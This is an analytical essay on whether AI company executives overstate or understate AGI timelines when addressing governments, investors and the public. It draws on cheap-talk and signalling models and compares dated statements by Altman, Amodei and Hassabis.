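# Developers' incentives to overstate or understate AGI timelines when addressing governments

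## What developers forecast, and which officials they tell

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly tell governments how soon they expect AI to match or surpass people. Officials who expect this soon may spend, regulate or restrict exports differently from those who don't. Investors hear the same forecasts when they value the companies. Whether people believe the forecasts can therefore affect the companies' finances and how they are regulated, which gives officials a reason to ask whether executives slant them.

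Whether a forecast benefits the speaker, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it is right are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. An executive can profit from a forecast she sincerely believes, and a forecast can come true even if the person who made it had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### AGI and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, traces the term to 1997, when it marked a contrast with "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules within one narrow field. OpenAI and others revived the term in the 2010s, and companies have since given it several meanings. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's agreement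 with Microsoft, a major investor, reportedly defined it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines by abilities that include being smarter than a Nobel laureate in most disciplines and working alone on tasks that take days or weeks.

AI could reach these thresholds in quite different years. AI that handled only routine office work might earn $100 billion, while a system that outdid Nobel laureates at reasoning might earn little at first. Differing thresholds also complicate comparisons between forecasters. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected that in five to ten years AI would be able to match humans at any task. The two men plainly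 disagreed about the pace of progress, but some of the gap may exist because they were forecasting different things.

AI Now argues, with good reason, that vagueness about definitions and time scales makes claims about AGI hard to contest. It also says that AI firms constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", but this overstates the forecasts it cites, which include "as little as two years" and Hassabis's five to ten. AI Now contrasts the companies' confidence with a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about whether a method would work, so the answers don't contradict any particular timeline. They also date from early 2025 and don't show what researchers think now.

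A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a similar level of AI, will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities by date, such as 10 percent by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2030 and 80 percent by the end of 2036. A single year leaves out the chance of earlier or later arrival. Two forecasters may both see a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2031, while one sees a 3 percent chance by the end of 2027 and the other sees a 20 percent chance.

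That difference can determine what an official should do. Suppose AGI would cause a loss *L* if it arrived by the end of 2027, and the government could avert the whole loss by spending *C* on preparation beforehand. Preparing is worth the money when the probability *p* of arrival by that date satisfies *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If preparation costs $1 billion and the loss would be $10 billion, the threshold is 10 percent. The official should prepare if the second forecaster is right and hold off if the first is. The official can't make this choice from the year 2031 alone, because both forecasters give it.

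Probabilities also make it possible to hold a forecaster to account. No outcome can disprove the claim that "AGI could arrive by 2027," or a single forecast of 10 percent. But if a forecaster gives probabilities for many dated, well-defined events, others can check whether those given 10 percent happened about one time in ten.

### Three ways to shade a forecast

Developers overstate AGI when they present it as nearer or more certain than they believe it is, and understate it when they present it as further off or less certain. For example, a hypothetical executive might define AGI as AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and privately hold the probabilities given above: 10 percent by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2030 and 80 percent by the end of 2036. Before a legislative committee, she could overstate or understate her view by changing the date, the definition or the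 confidence.

| What she changes | To overstate | To understate |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "AGI could be here by the end of 2027." | "We are planning for AGI in 2036." |
| Definition | She applies "AGI" to a system that can do most programming, which she expects in 2028. | She reserves "AGI" for a system that can do every job, manual work included, which she expects after 2040. |
| Confidence | "We will have AGI by the end of 2030." | "Nobody can say anything useful about 2030." |

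The first statement in the table is literally true, since something with a 10 percent chance could happen, but the committee will probably mistake 2027 for her central estimate. The claim about 2030 gives the right central date but states even odds as a certainty. If she wrote her probabilities down, someone reading her notes could spot either distortion.

A change of definition is harder to expose. If a system that does most programming arrives in 2028, the executive can cite it as proof that she was right, and a committee that never asked what she meant by AGI has no good reply. She can also combine methods, for instance by naming an early date and then hedging heavily, so that different listeners get different impressions.

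### Where officials hear forecasts

Testimony at a legislative hearing is the most visible channel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and anyone can read or watch what he said. Not every witness in Congress takes an oath, but federal law also punishes unsworn witnesses who knowingly make false statements in a committee's investigation. Sworn or not, a witness breaks the law only by saying something she knows is untrue. To convict an executive who wrongly predicted AGI by 2027, a prosecutor would have to show that she did not believe the prediction when she made it.

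Written submissions are better suited to later comparison because they have a date and fixed wording, and sometimes include a definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published one when the White House asked for views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. However, a developer can leave the probability or the definition out of a written submission without facing a follow-up question.

Private briefings leave much less of a public record. Executives and lobbyists meet ministers, legislators, agency staff and security officials, and some of those meetings are classified. US lobbying disclosures list the issues, the bodies that lobbyists contacted and the money involved, but not what anyone forecast. Outsiders learn that only if a participant talks or a document becomes public. The officials present can compare what they hear with the company's public statements, and can ask for details that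 an executive would not give in an open hearing.

Companies also advise governments through formal bodies. The US Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, created in 2024, included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company. US law requires many federal advisory committees to open their meetings and papers to the public, with exceptions. But the public papers tend to contain the committee's joint advice, so it is difficult to identify one member's forecast.

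Securities filings are written mainly for investors, but a government agency reviews them and any official can read the published version. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Drafts can stay confidential. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft, but didn't release the contents. OpenAI did the same a week later, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race* (2026) quoted its explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." Details of Anthropic's filing emerged in late September, when Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) described the prospectus, including a bet that AI will change the economy more than electricity did. In October,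 Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reported on the S-1 that gave the public its first full view of the company's finances.

A company is liable to investors for material misstatements in an S-1 registration statement, and the law on opinions is especially relevant to AGI forecasts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it omitted facts about the opinion's basis that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it. Lawyers also have strong reasons to add warnings to such opinions, so an S-1 is likely to sound more cautious than a speech by the company's chief executive.

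In all the public channels, outsiders can check what a company said and often the facts it offered in support, such as a model's test results. Nobody can check at the time whether the forecast is right. Finding out whether the speaker believed it requires other evidence, such as private messages or decisions that make sense only if the speaker did.

### Four explanations of a convenient forecast

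Suppose an executive tells a government that AGI is three years away, in a month when her company is seeking new investors and public support for data centers. This convenient timing could have come about in at least four ways.

A developer may deliberately misstate her timeline, telling officials that AGI is three years away when she thinks it is ten. Skeptics usually have this explanation in mind.

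She may instead choose which of her beliefs to mention. When officials ask about subsidies, she mentions her 10 percent chance that AGI arrives very early. When they ask about strict liability rules, she dwells on how uncertain everything is. This selective emphasis leaves each audience with a picture that differs from her own, but it is much safer for her than lying because each statement is defensible.

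Motivated reasoning influences the executive's belief before she states it. She accepts evidence for rapid progress after a brief look, but when a colleague brings her evidence of a slowdown, she asks for more data and looks for flaws. After some years she sincerely expects AGI within three years, and her diary matches her testimony, but her interests have still influenced her forecast.

The fourth possibility is a selection effect, which can occur without distorting anyone's reasoning. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to found, join and fund companies that try to build it. Imagine 400 researchers whose honest estimates of the arrival year fall evenly between 2028 and 2067, ten researchers to each year. Their average is between 2047 and 2048. If only the 80 who expect AGI by 2035 go to work for AGI companies, a government that consults the companies will hear an average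 between 2031 and 2032. That is 16 years earlier than the whole group's average, even though all 80 answered honestly. The 80 may also be right. Evidence such as early private correspondence could show whether real developers held their views before they had money at stake.

Here, a person overstates or understates a timeline when what she conveys differs from what she believes. Only deliberate misstatement and selective emphasis fit that definition. Selective emphasis fits even when each sentence is true, because it leaves listeners with a forecast that is earlier, later, more certain or vaguer than her own. In the other two cases her words match her belief, but the forecast may still be badly wrong, and an official may still have good reason to discount it because of who is making it.

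Officials need to know whether a developer is lying, speaking selectively or sincere, because the remedies differ. An oath or the threat of a lawsuit may deter a liar, and close questioning about probabilities and definitions can draw out what a selective speaker omitted. Neither helps much with a sincere believer, who will repeat the same forecast under oath. To check that forecast, officials would need others from people who have different interests or who did not choose to join the industry. More than one explanation can also apply at once. A company may attract believers whose stake in it then strengthens their belief, while its public relations staff pick the most useful parts of that belief to present.

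### What the companies have at stake

AI Now argues that the constant prospect of AGI has a "market-preserving function" because it keeps investors paying for the computing power that the largest AI companies depend on. It makes a similar point about warnings of catastrophe, which also portray the technology as immensely powerful. The argument is about who benefits, so it would hold whether or not the executives believed what they said.

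Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) on November 18, 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). With additional shares and a private placement, it raised about $119.5 billion, and by December 1 the stock was trading above $110, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic also has $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely cannot cancel, Dina (2026) wrote in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In early November, OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a private funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion it had sought, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). It gave investors a computing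 target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, though a target may include spending that OpenAI has not yet contracted for. OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Altman ruled out 2026 in September, citing safety, and on November 18 he again said that OpenAI would list but gave no date, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026). Google DeepMind has no shares of its own to sell, and its parent, Alphabet, earns large profits from advertising and other businesses, so Alphabet's value depends less on what DeepMind's leaders say about AGI. Google still plans to raise $80 billion of outside money for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines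 to watch* (2026). It also bought shares in Anthropic's private placement, which gives it a financial interest in whether investors believe a competitor's forecasts.

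## What theory predicts a self-interested forecaster will say

Companies that need this much outside money have a reason to make AGI sound near. They also have reasons to make it sound distant, because officials who expect AGI soon may want to control the companies as well as help them. Economic theory can't settle which reasons are stronger in a given company. It is more useful for working out how much an official can learn from a forecast when she knows the forecaster has something to gain.

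### Motives for short and long timelines

| What the company wants | Direction of the push | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Shorter | Investors pay more for profits that they expect sooner. |
| Public subsidy, including power and land for data centers | Shorter | Politicians prefer to pay for things that will matter while they are in office. |
| Support against a foreign rival | Shorter | A country with decades to spare has little reason to hurry. |
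| A calm public | Longer | People worry less about losing their jobs to a distant technology. |
| No strict regulation | Longer | Legislators can put off rules for something that is decades away. |
| No antitrust action | Longer | A dominant company looks more dangerous if it may soon own AGI. |
| No nationalization | Longer | A government may want to own a technology that could soon decide wars. |
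| A regulatory moat | Either | Officials must be worried enough to regulate, but not enough to stop the company. |

A regulatory moat is a set of rules that burdens new or smaller competitors more than the established firms that asked for them. Suppose a license to train large models costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and half for a company with $100 million. The large company can make the license more likely by telling officials that dangerous AI is close. But if officials believe AGI is a year away, they may prefer a pause or a government takeover. The large company would lose most from either, so it then has a reason to stress how much time is left. It might also prefer long timelines if the rules that keep out its rivals concern today's products, since a debate about AGI could delay those rules or replace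 them with harsher ones.

An early AGI date is also not enough to support the race argument. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. For example, if *A* exceeds *B* by 100, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone gains an expected 20 from its better chance of finishing first and loses 10 to the added danger.

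In a version with many rounds, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and the countries earn smaller returns while they wait. With the numbers above, and if each country commits to one pace, both will hold back only if each earns at least 10 × (1 − *p*)/*p* more per round from restraint than from accelerating alone. That margin is about 1.1 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and 10 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is likely soon, which suits a company that wants help to go faster. If *c* were above 20, however, an early date would make restraint easier, because the danger would also be close. To use the race argument, a company has to persuade officials both that AGI is near and that losing the race would be worse than the risks of hurrying. This last point is an inference about lobbying, since Abraham and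 colleagues assume that countries direct their companies and do not model what companies tell governments.

### How much a biased expert can convey

An official who knows about these motives won't take a forecast at face value, and the developer knows this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows what a well-informed speaker can still convey in this situation. It models cheap talk, which means statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't check at the time.

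Let *t* stand for how near AGI is, from 0 (very far away) to 1 (imminent). The developer knows *t*, while the official considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The developer sends her a message, and she then chooses *y*, the strength of the government's response. She wants *y* to equal *t*, so her loss is (*y* − *t*)². The developer also wants a stronger response when AGI is nearer, but it always wants a somewhat stronger one than she does, so its loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both know the size of this bias, *b*.

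Suppose, for illustration, that AGI will arrive within the next 30 years, where *t* = 1 means today and *t* = 0 means 30 years from now. A bias of 1/20 then means that the developer wants the official to act as if AGI were 18 months closer than it is.

Suppose a developer wants an official to believe that AGI will arrive 18 months sooner than the developer expects. Even this small difference prevents the developer from giving an exact forecast that is credible. If the official believed whatever number she heard, a developer that expected AGI in 10 years would say 8.5. She would learn to add 18 months, the developer would learn to subtract another 18, and soon she could learn nothing from the numbers.

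Rough forecasts can survive because a developer that has only a few messages to choose from can't exaggerate by just a little. Suppose it can say only that AGI is "distant", "in between" or "soon". The official takes each message to cover a range of dates and acts on the middle of the range. To keep the developer honest, the ranges must make it indifferent between neighboring messages exactly at the border between them. Its favorite response there, which is the border plus *b*, must lie halfway between the two responses that the messages would produce. For successive borders *a*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ and *a*ₙ₊₁, this condition becomes

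*a*ₙ₊₁ = 2*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*,

as Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, derives. Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* messages the extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and they must leave some room for the lowest range, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* has to be less than 1. When *b* is 1/20, three messages use up 0.6 and four would need 1.2. Three is the most that can work. The borders fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, the values that Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a paper named after Crawford and Sobel's, also compute.

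| Message | Range of *t* | Actual time to AGI | The official acts as if AGI were |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Distant" | 0 to 0.13 | 26 to 30 years | 28 years away |
| "In between" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 16 to 26 years | 21 years away |
| "Soon" | 0.47 to 1 | 0 to 16 years | 8 years away |

A developer that knows AGI is 17 years away wants the official to act as if it were 15.5 years away. Answering "in between" misses that target by 5.5 years and answering "soon" misses it by 7.5, so the developer tells the truth.

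An official who hears "soon" in this example learns that AGI will probably arrive earlier than she thought, and her best estimate falls from 15 years to 8. She still can't tell whether it is 2 years away or 14, because the developer would say "soon" in either case, even if it knew the answer and wanted to tell her. "Distant" is far more precise, because it goes against what the developer would like her to think. If the company wanted a weaker response than the official did, the ranges would be reversed: "soon" would mean within 4 years, and "distant" would mean 14 to 30. The same word from two companies can deserve quite different reactions, depending on what each company wants.

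Three messages is also the best case. Communication can always fail completely: the official ignores whatever the developer says, so the developer has no reason to say anything informative. This is the only possible outcome when *b* is 1/4 or more, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model. In the 30-year example, a developer that wanted the official to act as if AGI were 7.5 years closer could convey nothing to her. The official's uncertainty also hurts the developer. With the smaller bias of 18 months, the developer's average loss would be lower if it could bind itself to report exact dates, because only the 18-month disagreement would remain.

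A company that wants the largest possible subsidy regardless of how near AGI is cannot convey anything about *t* in this way, because it would always send whichever message brought the most money. It may still be able to make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, officials might believe a company that says AI will automate programming before laboratory work, if saying the reverse would help it just as much, while ignoring its dates for both.

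Even a bias that exists only when AGI is close can make a developer's forecasts of near dates imprecise. Dickhaut and colleagues work through a case in which the two sides agree completely at *t* = 0 and their disagreement grows with *t*, up to a bias of 0.03, or 11 months on the 30-year scale. However many messages the developer uses, the last one covers everything from about 0.71 to 1, which means any arrival within roughly the next nine years. An official could therefore get quite exact information about distant dates but only a vague "soon" about the near dates, which she most needs to tell apart.

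### Investors and regulators in the same audience

Crawford and Sobel model one speaker addressing one listener, but investors also read congressional testimony, and regulators also read prospectuses. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who addresses two listeners with different decisions to make. The model has two possible states of the world, and each listener chooses between two actions.

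Suppose AGI is either near or far. If they think it is near, investors will buy shares and regulators will impose strict rules. The invented numbers below are what a company gains when an audience learns the truth instead of believing the opposite.

| | Investors learn the truth | Regulators learn the truth | Both learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| AGI is far | −3 | +5 | +2 |

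If the company could speak to each audience privately, it would always tell investors that AGI is near and regulators that it is far, so neither would have reason to believe it. In public it has to give both the same answer, and it then does best by telling the truth, whether AGI is near or far. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their examples include a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

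Mutual discipline requires that the company's gains and losses with each audience depend on whether AGI is actually near. In the table, capital is worth more to the company when AGI is near, perhaps because it can use the money at once, and strict rules hurt more when AGI is far, because they burden ordinary products for decades. If saying "near" always gained the company 5 with investors and lost it 3 with regulators, it would say "near" in public whatever it knew, even though the two audiences have opposite interests.

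A company that would be honest with the government in private can have reason to mislead it in public. Suppose the company and a security agency both want the right level of protection against spies, so that telling the agency the truth gains the company 2 whether AGI is near or far. In a closed briefing, the company would be honest. At an open hearing, investors are also listening, and if AGI is far, honesty gains the company 2 with the agency but loses it 3 with the investors. The company therefore says "near" in both cases, and the agency learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. When officials and the company broadly want the same thing, subversion gives officials a reason to value private briefings, even though these leave a weaker record.

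A company can earn more by being vague than by giving either answer. If investors still buy shares and regulators still leave the company alone when they hear nothing definite, the company in the table earns 5 by staying vague and 2 by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a speaker in this position might refuse to speak in public. An executive before a committee can't easily do that, but she can say that AGI may come "sooner than people think" and that nobody knows the date.

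### When a claim costs something

Spending money can show a belief that talk can't, but only under certain conditions. The standard example, from the economist Michael Spence, is a worker who goes to college to show an employer that she is able. The signal works because college is harder for less able workers, so copying her isn't worthwhile for them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) contrasts such signals with ordinary talk.

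For a developer, the costly act might be signing a contract for $10 billion of computing power that it can't cancel. If it believes AGI is near, it expects the computing power to bring in $12 billion. If it doesn't, it expects only $4 billion, a loss of $6 billion. Suppose that appearing to believe in near AGI raises the value of the company's shares by $3 billion. A developer that doubts AGI is near would still lose $3 billion by signing, so the contract is good evidence of belief. If appearing to believe is worth $8 billion, the doubting developer gains by signing too, and the contract is very little evidence of belief. The contract is also weaker evidence if outside investors will bear the loss, or if the computing power would pay for itself by running ordinary chatbots.

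The political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks found that speakers in Crawford and Sobel's model can sometimes convey more if they can also waste money in public. Kartik (2005) develops this result in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*. Listeners can learn from the waste because a speaker with less to convey wouldn't find it worth the money.

A different branch of theory covers claims that officials can check. In its models, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a speaker can withhold information but not lie, and listeners can often learn something from silence. If a developer could prove that its newest model does a week of research unaided, and would benefit from proving it, an official may reasonably take its silence to mean that the model can't. This reasoning doesn't apply to a predicted date for AGI, because such a prediction is cheap talk.

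### Two arguments that AGI talk is good for business

The essay *AGI Hype* argues that AI companies gain when governments focus on AGI instead of "narrow AI" (tools limited to well-defined tasks), and it sets out four cases.

| | Policy targets narrow AI | Policy targets AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Rules don't fit the new technology; effect on industry unclear | Rules may be relevant; effect on industry unclear |
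| AGI doesn't arrive | Rules limit the industry's power; bad for industry | Ordinary products face few rules; good for industry |

By the essay's argument, companies have an incentive to prefer AGI-focused policy even if they doubt AGI is coming. If it doesn't arrive, they profit from products that legislators overlooked while discussing extinction. If it does, today's business models probably stop making sense, so the choice of policy matters less to them.

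The bottom row is reasonable, because legislators have limited attention. The top row is much weaker, because two effects that are both "unclear" need not be equal. A license requirement or a pause could cost a developer a great deal before AGI arrived, and just as much if it never did. The essay concedes that fear of AGI may increase support for regulation, but argues that governments end up putting competition with other countries first. That may often be true, but it makes the argument depend on how governments react. One commenter objected that the best policies for AGI might begin with present harms, because many of those harms have similar causes. In that case, attention to AGI need not shield current products.

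The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued in 2019 that near predictions attract more funding. Her reasoning was that someone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if it can succeed soon. Taylor's main example is Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years and later won major European funding for the Human Brain Project. Taylor also cites a 1992 *New York Times* report that some American computer scientists had privately suggested that colleagues exaggerated the threat from Japan's Fifth Generation computer project to win government money. Both cases fit the argument, but neither shows how much a shorter timeline increases funding. Measuring that would require comparing them with similar projects whose leaders promised less.

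Taylor's essay emphasizes self-deception and habits that protect short timelines from criticism, and doesn't claim that most people in the field are lying. For example, researchers told the AI critic Gary Marcus that if he wanted to point out what current methods couldn't do, he should offer his own solution. If critics must propose another route to AGI before anyone listens, people who think no route is close will have little to offer.

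Sincere belief explains much of the same behavior. Someone who expects AGI in five years would naturally raise money to build it and urge governments to prepare. To separate the explanations, one has to look where their predictions differ:

- If executives deliberately shorten their timelines to raise money, their forecasts should move earlier before funding rounds and be later in private than in public. A sincere forecaster's dates should follow technical results and stay the same behind closed doors. Timing alone is poor evidence, since companies also like to raise money just after a technical success.
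- If self-deception is at work, as Taylor mostly suggests, private and public forecasts will match. The telling comparisons are between people with the same technical knowledge and different stakes, or between one person's forecasts before and after she acquired a stake.
- If companies use AGI to distract officials, they should bring it up most when rules for current products are under discussion, and lose their enthusiasm for AGI rules that would bind them. A sincere believer should accept some costly AGI rules, though she might oppose a particular bill because she thinks it is badly designed.

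Funding can also strengthen the selection effect, with no dishonesty or self-deception, if investors favor the founders with the earliest dates.

### Where the models fit badly

Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave reputation out of their model, but a company that briefs the same officials for years has a reputation to protect. Suppose a false forecast brings in $1 billion now and will cost the company $2 billion in lost trust when it fails. If the company discounts future money by a sixth each year, a loss in two years is equivalent to about $1.4 billion today, which is enough to deter the forecast, while a loss in five years is equivalent to about $0.8 billion, which is too little. Concern for reputation therefore deters false forecasts about the next model more effectively than false forecasts about AGI. It has little effect when the forecast is too vague to be proved wrong or the executive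 expects to have left by the time it fails.

Longer conversations can help as well. Wolitzky describes a result by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, who found that speaker and listener can both do better than in Crawford and Sobel's model if they talk in several rounds and chance decides whether the conversation continues. A speaker who might not get another opportunity to explain has a reason to admit more at the start. Asking several companies can also reveal more than asking one, because an official can respond to disagreement in a way that they all dislike. But this approach can easily fail if companies sometimes make honest mistakes, because the official can't tell a mistake from a lie.

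The official in these models also knows exactly what the speaker wants. A real official may know that a company wants both investment and lighter regulation, but not which matters more to it at the time. Unless she knows whether the company wants her to do more or less, she can't tell whether "soon" is the broad message or the precise one.

The most serious mismatch is that the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the truth, while no developer knows when AGI will arrive. At most, a developer knows its own opinion and some unpublished results, so even a perfect method for removing strategic bias would only recover that opinion. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, but a developer sincerely estimates 10 after years of optimism. In the model, the developer has zero bias and the official can believe it, but she would still plan for AGI to arrive ten years too early.

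## The same forecast told to officials, the public and investors

If a developer adjusts its forecasts to suit each audience, we would expect it to give officials, investors and the public different dates at about the same time. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have made enough dated statements for a rough check. The table shows what they told officials next to the nearest comparable statements to other audiences.

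| Speaker | Date | Audience | Forecast | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 16, 2023 | US senators | "May take a long time" | AGI |
| Altman | May 22, 2023 | Public (OpenAI post) | Conceivably within ten years | AI that exceeds experts in most fields |
| Altman | November 2023 | Financial Times, while hoping for more money from Microsoft | "A long way to go" | AGI |
| Altman | January 2025 | Public (Bloomberg interview) | Probably by January 2029 | AGI |
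| Altman | May 8, 2025 | US senators | No date in his best-known remarks | AI as important as the internet, or more so |
| Amodei | April 2023 | Investors (Anthropic's pitch deck) | 2025 or 2026 | Leading AI companies too far ahead for others to catch |
| Amodei | July 25, 2023 | US senators | Two to three years | AI that helps many more people carry out biological attacks |
| Amodei | August 2023 | Public (podcast) | Two or three years | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation |
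| Amodei | February 2025 | Public and governments (statement on the Paris AI summit) | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" |
| Anthropic | March 6, 2025 | White House science office | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI |
| Hassabis | May 2, 2023 | Public (Wall Street Journal event) | A few years, maybe within a decade | AGI |
| Hassabis | May 24, 2023 | British prime minister | No date in the joint statement | "Existential threats", among other risks |
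| Hassabis | March 2025 | Reporters | Five to ten years | AI that matches people at any task |
| Hassabis | May 2025 | Google's developer conference | Just after 2030 | AGI |

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AGI "may take a long time." Six days later, he and two other OpenAI founders published *Governance of superintelligence*, in which they called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. New technical results are unlikely to explain the difference over so short a period. The statements don't contradict each other, because "may" allows for an earlier date, but a senator probably pictured a later date than a reader of the post did. The definitions widen the gap, because the founders described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI, which would presumably arrive first.

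The motive for such a difference is hard to find. At the same hearing Altman proposed licensing the most powerful models, and a nearer date would have made the proposal seem more urgent. The motive behind his remark to the Financial Times that November is also unclear. Investors usually prefer a short wait, but Altman was explaining why OpenAI needed much more computing power, and a company asking for a very large sum has to show that much of the work remains.

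By January 2025 Sam Altman's public forecast was much nearer. He told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during the new presidential term, and he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it." He had also begun to describe AGI as a smaller event. At a New York Times conference in December 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less." In May 2025 he testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China, where he compared AI's importance with the internet's and asked for investment in infrastructure. Unlike his Bloomberg forecast, that comparison gave no date to hold him to. In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term."

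In 2023, Amodei gave three audiences nearly the same window. His forecasts to senators and podcast listeners both ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and his company's pitch deck, which TechCrunch obtained, concerned the best models of 2025 and 2026. But he or his company attached different consequences to those years. Investors read that the leaders would become impossible to catch, senators heard about biological weapons, and podcast listeners heard about a machine that could pass for an educated person. Amodei may have emphasized what mattered most to each audience, or he may simply have been answering different questions. Either way, a senator who knew only the testimony could have missed how general a system Amodei thought might be two years away.

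Hassabis's forecasts changed least, though his dates moved later as time passed. In May 2023 he said "within a decade", which meant by 2033, and in March 2025 he said "five to ten years", which meant 2030 to 2035. At Google's conference in May 2025, the company's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted AGI before 2030, and Hassabis predicted it just after. His statements to officials are too sparse to show whether he gave them a different forecast. After he, Altman and Amodei met the British prime minister in May 2023, the joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed but gave no timeline.

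### Anthropic's submission to the White House

Anthropic (2025) answered the White House's request for views on its AI Action Plan with an unusually specific forecast and a full definition to go with it. It defined powerful AI by four properties:

- intellect at least equal to a Nobel laureate's in most disciplines, such as biology, mathematics and computer science
- the ability to use every interface open to a person who works at a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
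- the ability to reason through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The definition is demanding, and outsiders could check most of it, though they could disagree about what counts as "most disciplines". The date is less clear, because Anthropic and Amodei expressed it in several ways within five months.

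| Source | Wording | Latest arrival that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | It "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer | None |
| Amodei's statement on the Paris summit, February 2025 | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly no later than 2030 | End of 2030 |
| The submission's introduction | Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
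| The submission's section on definitions | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
| Anthropic's public post about the submission | "We expect" it "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |

Anthropic therefore gave the narrowest and firmest date to the public. In its post, Anthropic also attributed that date to Amodei's essay, where he had been far more tentative.

Suppose Anthropic's leaders privately saw a 25 percent chance of powerful AI by early 2027, 70 percent by January 2029 and 95 percent by the end of 2030. The essay, the Paris statement and the "could emerge" sentence would then be honest, but the introduction would present a 70 percent chance as a certainty, and the post would present a 25 percent chance as the expected outcome. If the leaders instead saw a 60 percent chance by early 2027, the post would be fair and the "could emerge" sentence would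 understate their view. No single set of beliefs makes every version a good summary. Anthropic had little to gain from giving blog readers a firmer date than it gave the White House, so careless editing is a more likely explanation than strategy. Either way, an official can't tell from the wording how likely Anthropic thought a 2027 arrival was.

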